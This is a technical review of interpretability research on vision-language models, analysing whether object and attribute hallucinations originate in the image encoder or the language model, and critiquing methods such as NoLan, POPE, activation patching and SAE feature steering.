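BEIT and GPT-J were trained separately, so LiMBeR is a good place to look for where image features turn into words. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) first examined the output of the linear layer. For 1,000 COCO pictures, they found the five words in GPT-J's vocabulary nearest to each output vector and measured how well those words matched the picture. The score was 19.17, about the same as the 19.22 for random vectors. They conclude that the linear layer does not translate pictures into words and that the translation happens inside GPT-J.

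They then looked for the neurons responsible by estimating how much each neuron in GPT-J's feed-forward layers contributed to the first noun of each caption. Disabling the 6,400 highest-ranked neurons, about 1.4% of the total, lowered the noun's probability by 80% on average. Disabling the same number of random neurons in the same layers had little effect. Some reduction was expected because the neurons were ranked by their influence on that noun, but its size suggests that the conversion depends on a small part of the network.

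One of these neurons responds to horses in pictures and makes GPT-J more likely to write "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden", though the method for identifying the words a neuron promotes is approximate. GPT-J never learned from pictures, so it must have learned the link between horses and racing from text. The picture activates this link, possibly before GPT-J has written "horse". A text-only run would miss such an association, and keeping the earlier words of the sentence constant would not remove it. Schwettmann and colleagues studied the first noun, which avoided most cases of runoff, so their results do not show whether a later "sandcastle" depends on similar neurons.

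Krojer and colleagues reached a different conclusion using LatentLens, a method that compares an image vector with the vectors the language model produces for words when processing almost 3 million short descriptions. In the nine combinations from the grid above, most image vectors were already close to relevant words at the input to the language model. They resembled text vectors from the middle of the model more than those from its first layer. This may be why Schwettmann and colleagues, who compared the linear layer's output only with GPT-J's input vocabulary, found nothing readable. However, Krojer and colleagues did not test BEIT with GPT-J.

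Even a reading of a single image vector can include something the language model added, depending on the method. LogitLens, an older technique, reads a vector as the word the language model would predict from it. For part of a picture that contained the written word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch", but LogitLens returned "potato" because the language model continued the familiar phrase "couch potato".

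Across 15 vision-language models, LatentLens made 68% of image vectors interpretable on average, compared with 24% for LogitLens. The criterion was generous, because GPT-5 counted a vector as interpretable if at least one of its five nearest words was related to the vector's part of the picture or to something elsewhere in it. The word didn't have to name something visible, so "fishing" would probably count for a picture of a fish even if nobody was fishing. The measure shows that image vectors lie near relevant words, but it cannot separate what the encoder represents from what usually accompanies it.

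An update from November 2026 reports a problem that resembles a text prior. In three of the models, a few text vectors were the nearest neighbours of most image vectors, whatever the picture showed. Krojer and colleagues removed these "hubs" by rescaling each dimension of the image and text vectors by its own mean and spread. Like a comparison between locations, this corrects a bias that is the same for every picture but does not remove a learned pairing.

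The researchers' most useful result for tracing where words come from came from retraining the translator with a different random seed. With the encoder, language model and training captions unchanged, only 2.5 of the five nearest words stayed the same on average. The new words usually had similar meanings, so this does not show that the translator invents objects, but it does show that the exact word depends on more than the encoder. When the researchers instead trained the translator to answer only whether an object was at the top or bottom of a picture, none of the original words remained, and the share of interpretable vectors fell from 72% to 38%. Retraining it on captions that mention men equally often with and without fish would test the word "man" more specifically.

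## Object and attribute errors in vision-language models: encoder or language model

Swapping parts shows that the encoder, the translator and the language model all influence the text, but not which of them caused a particular mistake. Several studies from 2026 try to find out, and their answers differ. *NoLan* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) traces most object errors to the language model. Two papers from August trace many errors to what the model gets from the picture. But these studies mostly examine different kinds of mistake, and some of the evidence on each side is weaker than it looks.

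### POPE: asking about one object at a time

Much of this work uses POPE, a benchmark that Li, Du and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023). They had found that CHAIR, an older measure of how often captions mention objects that aren't in the image, depends heavily on how the instruction is worded. LLaVA's CHAIRi was 10.5% when they asked for a short caption and 18.8% when they asked for a brief description.

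POPE instead uses yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there a fork in the image?" For each of 500 COCO pictures, it has three questions about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. The absent objects are random in one version and the most common objects in the dataset in another. In the "adversarial" version, they are the objects that most often appear with those in the picture.

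InstructBLIP, the best of the five models Li and colleagues tested, recognised about 94% of the present objects in every version of the test. Its precision and recall imply that it said "yes" to 16% of the random absent objects, 31% of the popular ones and 45% of the adversarial ones. Co-occurrence therefore increases false "yes" answers, even allowing for how common the objects are, but the association could be in any part of the model.

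A POPE score can also obscure a model's tendency to give the same answer regardless of the question. The original LLaVA answered "yes" to at least 95% of the questions, so its accuracy was 51 to 54%.

### CLIP on the questions LLaVA got wrong

LLaVA-1.5 combines CLIP's image encoder with a language model called Vicuna. Ren and colleagues took the questions from POPE's random version that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly and tested CLIP on them without Vicuna. They compared CLIP's vector for the picture with its vector for the text "A photo of a [object]" and counted a high similarity as a "yes". CLIP's accuracy was 83.01%, with 83.71% precision and 98.33% recall. They concluded that the encoder can detect the objects even when LLaVA-1.5 answers wrongly.

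These three scores are enough to work out what kinds of question the test contained. Suppose a "positive" is a question about a present object, and let π be the share of such questions. CLIP then gives:

- correct "yes" answers: 0.9833π
- missed objects: (1 − 0.9833)π = 0.0167π
- false "yes" answers: 0.9833π × (1 − 0.8371) / 0.8371 = 0.1913π

The two kinds of error must add up to 1 − 0.8301 = 0.1699. Therefore 0.2080π = 0.1699, and π is about 0.817. For every 1,000 questions, this gives:

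| | CLIP "yes" | CLIP "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object present | 803 | 14 | 817 |
| Object absent | 156 | 27 | 183 |

The object was in the image for 81.7% of the questions, so a system that always answered "yes" would have scored 1.3 points less than CLIP. CLIP rejected only 27 of the 183 absent objects, or 15%.

LLaVA's results support this reading. On the 3,000 questions of POPE's random version, it had a precision of 92.13% and a recall of 72.80%, which works out to 408 missed objects and 93 false "yes" answers. Missed objects therefore make up 81% of its errors, so most of what the paper calls hallucinations are failures to report something that was there.

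This greatly weakens the conclusion. CLIP accepted 98% of the objects that LLaVA missed, which is compatible with the encoder representing them, but it also accepted the object in 96% of all the questions, so this could reflect a low similarity threshold. A low threshold could also explain why CLIP accepted about 85% of the objects that LLaVA hallucinated, so that result doesn't show that the encoder caused the hallucinations. The similarities did carry some information, because CLIP accepted present objects somewhat more often than absent ones. A better test would set the threshold using other questions and report the two kinds of error separately.

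The test also relies on CLIP's text encoder, which LLaVA does not use, so any association between meals and forks could be in either encoder, as with Qu and Xie's results for CLIP. CLIP's similarity uses a single vector for the whole picture, while LLaVA receives a vector for each patch and so has access to more detail.

*A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from a similar test. It reports that CLIP reached 83.33% accuracy on POPE's random version and takes this as evidence that the encoder hallucinates. LLaVA scored 91.33% on the same test. Since LLaVA gets all its information about the picture from CLIP's image encoder, the encoder's features must contain more information than CLIP's similarity score reflects.

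CLIP's performance on object hallucination tests depends heavily on how its text encoder is used. *Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models* (2024) introduced OHD-Caps, a benchmark that tests whether CLIP scores a correct caption above versions with objects added or removed. *Do Vision Encoders Truly Explain Object Hallucination?* (2025) improved CLIP's result on this benchmark by up to 39.6% without retraining, by comparing the picture and caption in more detail. A low similarity score is therefore weak evidence that the vision encoder fails to represent an object. *SDCD* (2026) nevertheless links object hallucination to the vision encoder, arguing that it relies on local texture when an object's overall shape is unclear.

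### Answers that resemble the text-only answer

For their second piece of evidence, Ren and colleagues compared LLaVA's output with and without the picture. They used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution p is from another, q:

KL(p, q) = sum over all words of p × log(p / q)

The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical, and it averaged 1.20 for correct answers and 0.46 for wrong ones. The researchers infer that the text prior has more influence when LLaVA hallucinates. In one persuasive example, a larger LLaVA model produced "seven" for a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs, whether or not it received the picture.

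The averages are harder to interpret, because uncertainty alone can lower the divergence. Suppose that LLaVA gives "yes" and "no" equal probabilities without the picture. If the picture raises one answer to 95%, the divergence is 0.49. If it raises that answer only to 65%, the divergence is 0.05, even though the text prior favours neither answer. Wrong answers tend to be less certain, and poor image features would make them so. A small divergence therefore shows that the picture changed the answer probabilities little, but not whether the encoder or the language model was responsible.

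The paper's appendix defines hallucination as a response that hardly depends on the picture, which makes the link between hallucination and a small divergence true by definition. The definition also excludes errors that depend strongly on the picture, such as mistaking a knife for a fork.

A POPE question also gives the text-only run very little context. "Is there a fork in the image?" mentions no plate or food, so the run can measure only how readily the model answers "yes" about forks in general. Without images, LLaVA was right 47.57% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

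Captions give the text-only run more information because it also receives the words written so far. In LLaVA's longer responses, the average divergence fell from 1.36 at the first token to 0.42 at the thirteenth, which Ren and colleagues interpret as a growing risk of hallucination. That may be partly right, but the divergence could also fall because the earlier words already describe the picture, as "broccoli" did in the missing-fork example.

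### Subtracting the text-only prediction

The researchers' remedy, also called NoLan, changes how the model chooses each word. A language model gives every candidate word a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. NoLan calculates the logits with and without the picture and combines them:

new logit = logit with image + α × (logit with image − logit without image)

In the simpler version, NoLan-Base, α is 1. Suppose a picture shows a fish in a net, the text so far is "a fish and a", and the only candidates are "man" and "net":

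| All values invented | Logit of "man" | Logit of "net" | Probability of "man" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the image | 3.0 | 1.0 | 88% |
| With the image | 3.0 | 2.5 | 62% |
| After subtraction, α = 1 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 27% |

The picture raises the logit of "net" by 1.5, and the rule adds another 1.5, which is enough to make "net" the more likely word.

The difference between the two logits is the log-odds of "man" against "net". By the identity in the first section, it is the sum of the text prior and the evidence from the image, here 2 + (−1.5) = 0.5. The rule leaves the prior unchanged and multiplies the image evidence by 1 + α, so with α = 1 the log-odds become 2 + 2 × (−1.5) = −1. If one always picks the most probable word, this is equivalent to MILAN's formula with λ = α / (1 + α), or 0.5 when α is 1.

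A second version, NoLan-Plus, uses a larger α when the two outputs are more alike. Its formula gives an α of 1.59 at the average divergence for wrong answers and 1.45 at the average for correct answers, so α may not vary much in practice.

### Why a better answer does not locate the error

Subtraction acts only on the model's outputs. If two different faults produce the same outputs, it corrects them equally well. Suppose a clear view of the net should contribute −3 to the log-odds of "man":

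| All values invented | Evidence in the features | Weight given by the language model | Log-odds with the image | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The encoder represents the net poorly | −1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| The language model underuses good features | −3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

The text prior is 2 in both rows. Subtraction fixes both errors, although the first began in the encoder and the second in the language model.

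Subtraction can also make some errors worse. Suppose the translator has learned to pair fish with "man", which adds 2 to the logit of "man" whenever fish features arrive. With the picture, "man" now has a logit of 5 and "net" still has 2.5. The text-only run has no fish features, so the rule counts the added 2 twice, as if it were evidence from the image. The logits become 7 and 4, and the probability of "man" rises from 92% to 95%. An association in the encoder would have the same effect. Subtraction is therefore a poor way to remove the fish-and-man confound from explanations of an encoder, unless the confound is entirely in the language model.

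### The gains on POPE

NoLan-Plus raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on COCO images from 83.29% to 87.11% in the random version of POPE and from 78.96% to 83.83% in the adversarial version. The largest gain across three models and three image datasets was 8.38 points.

The baseline makes these gains look larger than they are. It picks each answer at random according to its probability, so it sometimes gives an unlikely one. Greedy decoding instead always picks the most probable word. Yin, Si and Wang (2025) report in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* that greedy decoding alone gives LLaVA-1.5 an accuracy of 87.1% on the random version, almost exactly NoLan-Plus's score.

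In the NoLan example, LLaVA is asked about a cell phone that is not in the picture and gives "no" a probability of 91.2%. Sampling from these probabilities gives the wrong answer 8.8% of the time, while greedy decoding is never wrong. If the text prior is neutral, NoLan-Base doubles the log-odds and lowers the sampling error rate to 0.9%, but it doesn't change which answer is more likely. The important comparison is therefore between greedy decoding with and without NoLan-Base.

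Yin and colleagues made this comparison for related methods, though not for NoLan. One of these, visual contrastive decoding (VCD), subtracts the output for a distorted picture, and it mainly made LLaVA say "yes" more often. This raised accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6% on questions where LLaVA had said "yes" too rarely, but lowered it from 80.9% to 78.0% on a set where LLaVA already said "yes" too often. They got similar gains by adding an instruction to answer "yes" if possible.

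NoLan's effect on the two kinds of error differs between models. The counts below follow from the reported precision and recall on the random version's 3,000 questions:

| Model and decoding | Accuracy | Missed objects | False "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, random choice | 83.29% | 408 | 93 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, NoLan-Plus | 87.00% | 358 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, random choice | 83.70% | 481 | 8 |
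| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, NoLan-Plus | 88.63% | 245 | 96 |

Both kinds of error became rarer for LLaVA. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose by almost 5 points because it found more of the objects that were present, but it also reported absent objects twelve times as often. The method was meant to reduce hallucination, but it increased hallucination in the strict sense for Qwen2.5-VL.

### When the image makes a wrong attribute more likely

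A model can also recognise an object but get one of its properties wrong, for example by calling a denim jacket leather. Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026), in *When Visual Signals Mislead*, tested whether the text prior drives such errors. They asked three vision-language models whether objects had certain colours, materials or states, and calculated two quantities for each question:

visual signal = logit of "yes" with the image − logit of "no" with the image

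prior signal = logit of "yes" with a plain grey image − logit of "no" with a plain grey image

The analysis covers 10,791 cases in which the correct answer was "no" (3,597 questions for each of the three models). Errors had a rank correlation of 0.755 to 0.835 with the visual signal and 0.066 to 0.177 with the text prior signal. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the visual signal explains individual errors much better than the text prior does.

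The first correlation holds almost by definition, because the visual signal is the model's preference for "yes" after it receives the image, and an error occurs exactly when that preference is zero or more. The visual signal also includes the text prior, as the researchers' equation shows, so the difference between the two signals would better estimate what the image contributed.

The weak correlation for the prior signal is more informative, but it does not rule out a large effect. If the prior added 2 to every question's preference for "yes", it could cause most of the errors without correlating with them, because it would never vary. The prior also depends only on the question, so it cannot explain why a model is wrong about one brown jacket and right about another.

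The researchers also found 278 conflict cases, in which the model favoured "yes" for the grey image and "no" for the real one. None of these could be errors, because "no" was always the correct answer, but they show that a real image can overturn the prior. Judging how often this happens would require comparing them with the cases in which the model favoured "yes" for both images.

The contrast between colour and material is stronger evidence. The correlation between the prior signal and the rate of false "yes" answers was 0.420 across 49 colour words, but only 0.034 for material words. Subtracting a calibrated share of the prior signal lowered the false "yes" rate for colours by 11.6 to 17.4 points. For materials, it made no difference in two of the models. In LLaVA, it lowered the rate by 7.2 points but raised the share of missed materials by 7.1 points.

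For colours, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's false "yes" rate fell from 33.8% to 22.2%, but the reported scores imply that the share of correct colours it missed rose from 16% to 28%. Much of the change therefore came from the model answering "yes" less often overall. Still, this result is hard to reconcile with the claim that the text prior is unimportant for colours.

For rubber, paper and leather, the prior signal was zero or negative, yet the models still wrongly said "yes" to many pictures. Subtracting zero changes nothing, and subtracting a negative number makes "yes" more likely, so removing the text prior cannot correct these errors. They must arise when the model receives the image. Some other material errors came from the labels. Of 20 supposed errors about steel, 18 involved objects that did look metallic, and correcting for this reduced the error rate from 45.5% to 4.5%.

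Some of the information about the difficult materials reached Qwen's language model, which then failed to use it, so the encoder cannot be assumed to be at fault. Zhang and colleagues followed the visual signal through the language model's 36 layers. For these materials, the signal's average was about 35 times its spread near layer 17, but less than 0.9 times its spread in the last layer. A probe trained on layer 28 lowered the false "yes" rate by 10.8 points, but raised the share of present materials that were missed by 5.6 points. The researchers reduced the errors by training small adapters on the image side, but this does not prove that the errors began there, just as NoLan's gains do not prove that they began in the language model.

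### Activation patching in five models

Activation patching, roughly the reverse of ablation, involves damaging a network's input and then restoring one internal part to see how much of the original behaviour returns. Liu, Zhong and colleagues applied it to five models in their May 2026 paper, *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, using 1,000 questions per model from POPE's adversarial version.

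They ran each question three times. The first run used the normal image vectors. The second added enough noise to them to reduce accuracy to chance. The third kept the noise but gave one component, the attention or feed-forward part of a single layer, the output it had produced in the first run. The component's effect is:

effect = margin after restoring it − margin with noise

The margin is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the wrong answer. If the margin is 4 in the normal run, 0 with noise and 1 after restoring a component, that component's effect is 1, a quarter of the drop the noise caused.

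The researchers then compared these effects between correct and hallucinated answers and found a clear difference for 26 to 48 components in each model. They assigned components with larger effects on correct answers to a "grounding pathway" and those with larger effects on hallucinated answers to a "hallucination pathway".

Weakening the second group reduced hallucinations by 40 to 76% and lowered accuracy by at most 2 points. Weakening the same number of random components slightly increased hallucinations in the three models where the researchers tried this. Switching off the grounding pathway reduced accuracy to chance in all five models. These results are good causal evidence that the two groups do different things. The smallest reduction in hallucinations is uncertain because it involves few errors. In LLaVA-v1.6, the hallucination rate fell from 5% to 3%, or from about ten errors to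 six if half of the 400 test questions concerned absent objects.

The study does not show that the language model causes the errors, because the researchers patched only components of the language model. They added noise after the encoder, and the outputs they restored came from a run that used the encoder's normal features. If the encoder represents a fork that is not in the image, the language model's components will pass that mistake on, and weakening some of them may keep the fork out of the answer.

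The same problem affects one of the paper's main findings. When the model hallucinated, restoring the grounding components pushed it towards the wrong answer instead of the right one. Liu and colleagues suggest that the text prior had redirected what these components represent. But the normal run also gave the wrong answer, so restoring any component that helps carry the decision would push the model in that direction. The finding fits equally well with a language model that faithfully uses misleading features.

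The researchers next tried the same changes on AMBER, a benchmark that covers several kinds of error. Mistakes about relations between objects fell by 36 to 47% in three of the five models, but mistakes about attributes fell noticeably in only two, by 17% and 23%. Object and attribute errors therefore seem to depend partly on different components, which supports treating the evidence from NoLan and from Zhang and colleagues separately.

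### A blurred bowl and an imagined microwave

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, instead classify object errors by what happens when part of the picture is removed. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to describe 500 COCO pictures and used CHAIR to find objects it mentioned that were not in them. In the middle-to-late layers, LLaVA's attention to the picture was about as strong when it named an absent object as when it named a present one, so ignoring the image is not enough to explain the errors.

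For each false word, the researchers covered the parts of the picture that had received the most attention and generated the description again. If the word disappeared, they attributed the error to visual uncertainty, as when LLaVA wrote "bowl" because of a round, ceramic-looking area. If the word remained and the attention moved elsewhere, they attributed the error to a contextual prior, as when LLaVA mentioned a microwave in a kitchen that had none. Errors from visual uncertainty were about twice as common as errors from contextual priors.

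This test is useful because it changes the model's input, but the two groups do not correspond exactly to the encoder and the language model. If LLaVA adds "man" to a description of a fish while its attention is on the fish, covering the fish may remove both "fish" and "man" from the text. The test would then attribute "man" to visual uncertainty, even if the language model had added it only because of the word "fish". The test could therefore overestimate the share of visual errors.

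The opposite mistake is also possible, because covering one part of a kitchen leaves the rest visible. An encoder that has learned to associate kitchens with microwaves may still produce features that suggest a microwave. The word "microwave" would then stay in the description and count as a contextual prior, even though the association was in the encoder. Covering areas of the same size elsewhere in the image would give a baseline for how often a word disappears just because the description has changed.

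### Different errors and different comparisons

The studies seem to conflict largely because they examine different errors. NoLan's evidence comes mainly from objects that LLaVA failed to report. The patching study examines false claims about objects, and Zhang and colleagues examine false claims about properties. A text prior could cause many object errors yet contribute little when a model mistakes other materials for leather.

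NoLan and the masking study disagree more directly. Both test LLaVA-1.5-7B on objects in COCO pictures, but Ren and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to the language model, while Wang and colleagues attribute about two thirds of them to uncertain visual evidence. The contrast is more surprising because NoLan uses yes-or-no questions and the masking study uses descriptions. A description gives the language model more text to continue, so one would expect the text prior to matter more there.

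Part of this disagreement is about which of two causes to name. Suppose LLaVA is shown an object that is not a bowl, and the text prior contributes 1 to the log-odds of "bowl". If the view of the object is blurred and contributes 0, LLaVA writes "bowl". A clear view, contributing −3, would have prevented the error, and so would a prior of −1. NoLan's comparison would correctly show an answer close to the text-only one, while the masking test might trace the same word, also correctly, to a blurred region.

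The language model can also take over some of the encoder's work. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) weakened CLIP's features in three vision-language models by disabling some of the attention that gives each patch information about its surroundings. The language model could largely make up for the loss. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the encoder had already identified the object, and some errors may occur only when the representation is poor and the language model fails to compensate for it. Separating the two causes requires following the same errors through the model. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) does this for basic visual tasks by probing the encoder, the translator and the language model's output.

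## Steering single encoder features on a blank image

Photographs usually show several things at once, which makes it hard to trace a word in a description to one of them. Ferrando and colleagues instead give a vision-language model a plain white image, add one feature to the encoder's internal vectors, and ask the language model what the image shows. If the answer mentions a man, that detail cannot have come from the image, because the image is blank.

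### Splitting features with a sparse autoencoder

The method needs separate pieces of information to add. Single neurons are poor candidates because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Ferrando and colleagues therefore train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the kind of network that TEXTER uses for vision transformers. It rewrites each of the encoder's vectors as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. For an encoder vector z, it computes:

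code = TopK(z × W_enc + b_enc)

reconstruction = code × W_dec + b_dec

The W and b terms are learned weights and constants. The code has 8,192 numbers, of which TopK keeps the 25 largest and sets the rest to zero. Training on ImageNet pictures makes the reconstruction as close to z as possible. Each row of W_dec is a dictionary vector called an SAE feature, which might stand for something like fur or branches.

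An SAE feature may not match a single human concept. If fingers and tench nearly always appear together in the training pictures, one SAE feature that covers both takes up only one of the 25 places. It is also unclear how to tell a good SAE feature from a bad one. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found that the standard measures of SAE feature interpretability do not correlate with one another. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs with some of their weights frozen at random values came within 3 to 8% of fully trained ones when a probe used five SAE features. Those tests were on language models, but they are a reason to treat an SAE feature as a direction in the encoder's vectors until other evidence links it to a concept.

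### One vector at every position

The main experiments use Gemma 3 27B, a vision-language model from Google. Its encoder produces 4,096 vectors for each picture. The researchers give it the white image and change every vector at a middle layer in the same way:

new vector = old vector + α × SAE feature

Ferrando and colleagues chose the steering strength α using 500 SAE features. After a feature is steered, the rest of the encoder, the translator and the language model run as usual. The prompt asks for one sentence about a highlighted element and specifies its opening words, "The highlighted element in the image is a". Black images and random noise gave similar results. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) had already shown that changing one SAE feature in the encoder can steer LLaVA's output. Ferrando and colleagues use the steered output as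 an explanation of the feature.

The usual alternative starts from top-activating pictures, as MILAN does. Researchers take the five pictures that most strongly activate an SAE feature and ask a language model what the pictures have in common. They either mask everything outside the active regions or highlight those regions with a heatmap.

Top images show what activates an SAE feature, while steering shows how the feature's vector affects the rest of the system. Suppose a feature activates on grass only when an animal is nearby, like one of the neurons in the MILAN paper. Its top images would include animals, but steering might produce only "grass". Both results would be accurate but incomplete.

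### What the blank image leaves in place

With a white image, the words in an explanation can't come from the picture's contents. The image also lacks most of the other information that the encoder would extract from a photograph, so the language model receives a fish vector without vectors for water, boats or hands.

The word "man" could still come from other sources. The SAE feature may itself combine fish and fingers, or the encoder's later layers may add something about people when they receive a fish vector. In both cases, "man" would reflect the encoder. But the translator can still pair fish with "man", and the language model can still add a man after writing "fish". The encoder also learned from captions, so, as with CLIP, its vectors may already reflect some habits of caption writers.

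The language model may describe an object even when no vector is added. Ferrando and colleagues gave three sizes of Gemma 3 the white image and the steering prompt, without steering. The versions with 4 and 12 billion parameters described white space. The 27-billion version, which wrote most of the paper's explanations, described a "stylized depiction of a bird in flight". The researchers suggest that the unnatural input may be the cause. The prompt may also contribute, since it states that the image highlights something. This single output does not show how often the model invents a bird, but it makes "bird" in an explanation weaker evidence that the feature represents birds.

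Other models make similar errors. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro about images without supplying any. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Adding instructions common in evaluations raised the rate to between 90 and 100% for most models. A fluent description therefore doesn't show that the steering vector had a clear effect.

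The way the researchers add the vector could also influence the wording. An object in a photograph occupies only some positions, but steering adds the same vector everywhere, so the language model may describe it as a texture, a repeating pattern or a background. Steering did produce many descriptions of patterns and textures, which Ferrando and colleagues see as a strength of the method. Some of these descriptions may be correct, but it would help to know how often the same words appear when the vector represents an object.

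### Random vectors and other SAE features

To test whether the explanations depend on the particular vector, the researchers repeated the experiment for 1,000 SAE features. They replaced each feature's vector with a random vector of the same length and, separately, with the vector of another randomly chosen feature. They then scored the resulting text as if it described the original feature.

The two most useful scores, AUROC and average activation, use generated pictures, as in CoSy. AUROC is the same measure as CoSy's AUC, with random ImageNet pictures for comparison. Average activation is the SAE feature's mean response to the generated pictures. The other two scores, IoU and the CLIP score, use the ImageNet pictures that activate the SAE feature most. IoU measures the overlap between the active region and the region a segmentation model selects from the description. The CLIP score measures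 how well the description matches the active region.

| Vector added to the white image | AUROC | Average activation | IoU | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The SAE feature itself | 0.691 | 0.353 | 0.204 | 0.186 |
| Random vector of equal length | 0.439 | 0.008 | 0.149 | 0.179 |
| A different SAE feature | 0.448 | 0.008 | 0.138 | 0.161 |

The last row is the stronger control. Random vectors may be unlike anything the encoder normally produces, so they may lead to vague text, whereas another SAE feature should lead to an equally specific description of the wrong thing. The prompt, translator and language model are the same in both cases, so a fixed text prior cannot explain the difference between 0.691 and 0.448. This is good evidence that the explanations depend on the added vector.

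The other two scores are less informative. A random vector got 73% of the correct vector's IoU and 96% of its CLIP score, so a description can score fairly well on both even if it has little to do with the SAE feature.

Neither control can test whether a single word, such as "man", came from the encoder or the language model. Suppose a fish vector leads to "a man holding a fish", and the language model added the man because of the fish. As with CoSy, the description still scores well, while a different vector leads to "a red car", which scores badly. This confirms that the fish vector matters, but "man" and "fish" disappear together when the vector changes, so the controls can't separate them. A useful control would keep "fish" in the description and vary only the evidence for a man.

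### Combining the vector with top images

Steering alone had the lowest AUROC in each of these comparisons, and combining it with top images had the highest. In the combined method, the researchers add an SAE feature's vector while the encoder processes that feature's five top images.

| Encoder, layer and display of top images | Steering | Top images | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, middle layer, masks | 0.675 | 0.723 | 0.788 |
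| Gemma 3, middle layer, heatmaps | 0.675 | 0.791 | 0.838 |
| Gemma 3, later layer, masks | 0.773 | 0.782 | 0.810 |
| InternVL3, middle layer, masks | 0.655 | 0.768 | 0.823 |

For Gemma 3's middle layer with masks, adding the vector raised AUROC from 0.723 to 0.788, so the vector seems to provide information the language model did not get from the pictures alone. However, the controls in the appendix cover only steering on a blank image. Adding a random vector to the top images might also change the descriptions, for example by making them more general, so the combined method needs its own control.

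Steering can also help identify which top-image explanations to trust. Those more similar to the steering explanation tended to score higher. This makes sense because the steering explanation describes a blank image, so the contents of the top images cannot affect it. But both methods used the same language model, so their explanations could also agree because of a shared text prior.

### Birds and branches

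Ferrando and colleagues argue that steering avoids "contextual bias", in which an explanation names something that merely accompanies what the SAE feature represents. In one example, the top-image explanation was "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while the steering explanation described intertwining branches with small, dark berries. If the SAE feature represents branches, the bird appears in the first explanation only because birds often sit on branches.

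To measure the bias, the researchers selected the 300 SAE features with the largest difference in IoU between the two methods. Gemma 3 27B then sorted each explanation into "background", "animal" or "other". The table shows the number and percentage of these features for which steering gave a background explanation and another method gave an animal one.

| Encoder and display | Top images | Top images and steering |
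|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, masks | 23 (7.7%) | 12 (4.0%) |
| Gemma 3, heatmaps | 125 (41.7%) | 116 (38.7%) |
| InternVL3, masks | 19 (6.3%) | 13 (4.3%) |
| InternVL3, heatmaps | 125 (41.7%) | 117 (39.0%) |

The paper reports the 125 cases with Gemma 3 and heatmaps as 47.7%, both in its table and in the text. But 125 of 300 is 41.7%, the figure it gives for the same count with InternVL3. The percentage is probably a misprint, although a count of 143 would also give 47.7%. The difference affects the paper's claim that the combined method inherits some of steering's resistance to the bias, because adding the vector removed only nine cases if 125 is correct, but 27 if the count should be 143.

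The paper reports 0% for steering, but this appears to follow from the definition. A case counts only if steering gave a background explanation, which rules out an animal explanation. The table does not count the opposite error, in which steering describes a background for an SAE feature that represents an animal. That error is plausible if filling the whole image with one vector makes it look like a texture. The choice of SAE features also favours steering if, as the discussion implies, the researchers looked for cases where steering's IoU was higher. The 300 chosen features are about 4% of the 7,690 active SAE features, so the results do not show how common the bias is overall.

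The examples are still informative because IoU measures where the SAE feature is active. If "branches" matches that region much better than "bird", the branch explanation is probably more accurate. The feature could still depend on the animal being present, as with the grass neuron.

Hiding the animal appears to help much more than adding the vector. With Gemma 3, top images led to 125 cases of contextual bias when shown with heatmaps, which leave the surroundings visible, but only 23 with masks, which cover them. Heatmaps still had the higher AUROC (0.791 against 0.723). This is compatible with more contextual bias, because an explanation that mentions a bird unnecessarily loses little in tests with generated pictures.

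### Larger language models

Steering explanations improved as the language model grew from 4 to 12 to 27 billion parameters. AUROC and average activation increased, and IoU and CLIP scores tended to rise. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) confirms that all three sizes share one frozen encoder, so the SAE features were identical. But the models also differed in training data. The smallest was trained on 4 trillion tokens and the largest on 14 trillion. Each size also needs its own translator, because the models' word vectors differ in length.

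A larger language model may be better at putting the same vector into words. It may also know more about what usually accompanies an object and add those details. The scores are evidence against a simple version of this second explanation, because they depend on how strongly the generated pictures activate the SAE feature in the encoder. Added details can raise the scores only if they lead to pictures that the feature responds to. In the controls, the 27-billion model's descriptions scored slightly below chance when the vector was wrong.

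The harder case is a prior that takes effect after the model has recognised the main object. Suppose an SAE feature has an activation of 2 on fish and 0 everywhere else. Of 100 comparison pictures, 95 contain no fish, and the other five have an average activation of 0.6.

| Description (all values invented) | Share of the picture showing fish | Average activation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| "fish" | 50% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
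| "man holding a fish" | 20% | 0.4 | 0.95 |

The man takes up space, so the average activation falls by 60%, while AUROC barely changes. Average activation is therefore the better score for detecting unnecessary objects. It rose with model size, so larger models probably did not just add more of these objects. But a model that recognises more SAE features could have a higher average even if it also adds more unnecessary objects. Better wording therefore explains the overall trend better than a stronger tendency to add "man", but does not rule that tendency out.

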